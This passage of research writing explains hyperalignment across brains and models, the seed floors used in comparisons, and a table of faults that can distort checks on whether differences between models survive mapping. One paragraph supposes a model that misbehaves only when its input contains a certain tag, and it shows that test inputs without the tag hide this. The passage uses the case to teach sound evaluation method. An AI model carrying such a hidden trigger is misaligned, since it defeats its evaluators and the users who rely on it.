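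The differences that survive alignment can also help predict behaviour. Feilong, Guntupalli and Haxby (2021), in *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, used scans of 876 people to predict general intelligence from the connections between brain regions, always testing on people outside the training data. With scans recorded during mental tasks, fine-grained connections explained 27.3% of the variance in intelligence after hyperalignment and 17.6% without it, averaged over 360 regions. Hyperalignment improved the prediction in every region. The alignment maps contained no information about test scores, so they can't have created this relationship. The result is still a correlation, but researchers who study language models can test for a causal effect by steering the model along the surviving direction.

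In brain research, Haxby and colleagues report that maps fitted on a film work for other experiments, while maps fitted on a narrow set of stimuli generalise poorly. They also report that canonical correlation analysis did worse than rotations unless researchers constrained it to be nearly orthogonal. *Boosting hyperalignment performance with age-specific templates* (2026) raises the possibility that a consensus built from one age group suits other ages less well. A consensus built from similar models could likewise suit a different kind of model less well. *Effects of connectivity hyperalignment (CHA) on estimated brain network properties* (2024) warns of the opposite error, mistaking leftover misalignment for a difference between individuals or groups.

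### How the check goes wrong

Most faults in the procedure leave a recognisable trace, but only if one runs the extra comparison that reveals it.

| Fault | Effect on the result | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing inputs were part of the fit | The map cancels the difference on them, so retention is too low | Retention rises after refitting without those inputs |
| No seed floor | Seed variation counts as a surviving difference | Two copies of one model give a similar figure |
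| Test inputs never bring out the difference | The ratio divides by a number close to zero | The difference before mapping is near the floor, and retention swings widely between seeds |
| Training differs in a second way | The surviving difference may be the wrong one | Unrelated control inputs differ just as much |

A low retention figure means little until one has checked that the test inputs trigger the known difference. Suppose someone tests a map on a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a certain tag, but leaves the tag out of the test inputs. The models will look the same both before and after mapping. This doesn't show that the map erased the difference, because the difference never appeared in the test.

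The floor also has to come from models trained with the same objective as the ones being compared. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained 101 medical image models under controlled conditions, most of them from the same pretrained starting point, and measured the overlap in nearest neighbours between models that differed only in seed. For small models trained on chest X-rays to predict diagnostic labels, the overlap was 0.062. With the same architecture and images but other training objectives, it was between 0.411 and 0.653. Someone who applied a floor from one of those other objectives to two label-trained models would mistake a change of seed for a large difference.

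The same experiments show how a shared seed can confound a comparison of training data. Two models trained on different patients with the same seed had an overlap of 0.780. The natural choice of floor is the overlap between two models trained on the same patients with different seeds, which was 0.594. Comparing these two figures is unfair because only the first pair shares a seed, and it makes models trained on different patients look more alike than two copies of one model. When both the patients and the seed differed, the overlap was 0.590, almost exactly at the floor. Changing the patients therefore made hardly any difference beyond that of changing the seed, so there was no effect of training data for a map to preserve or erase.
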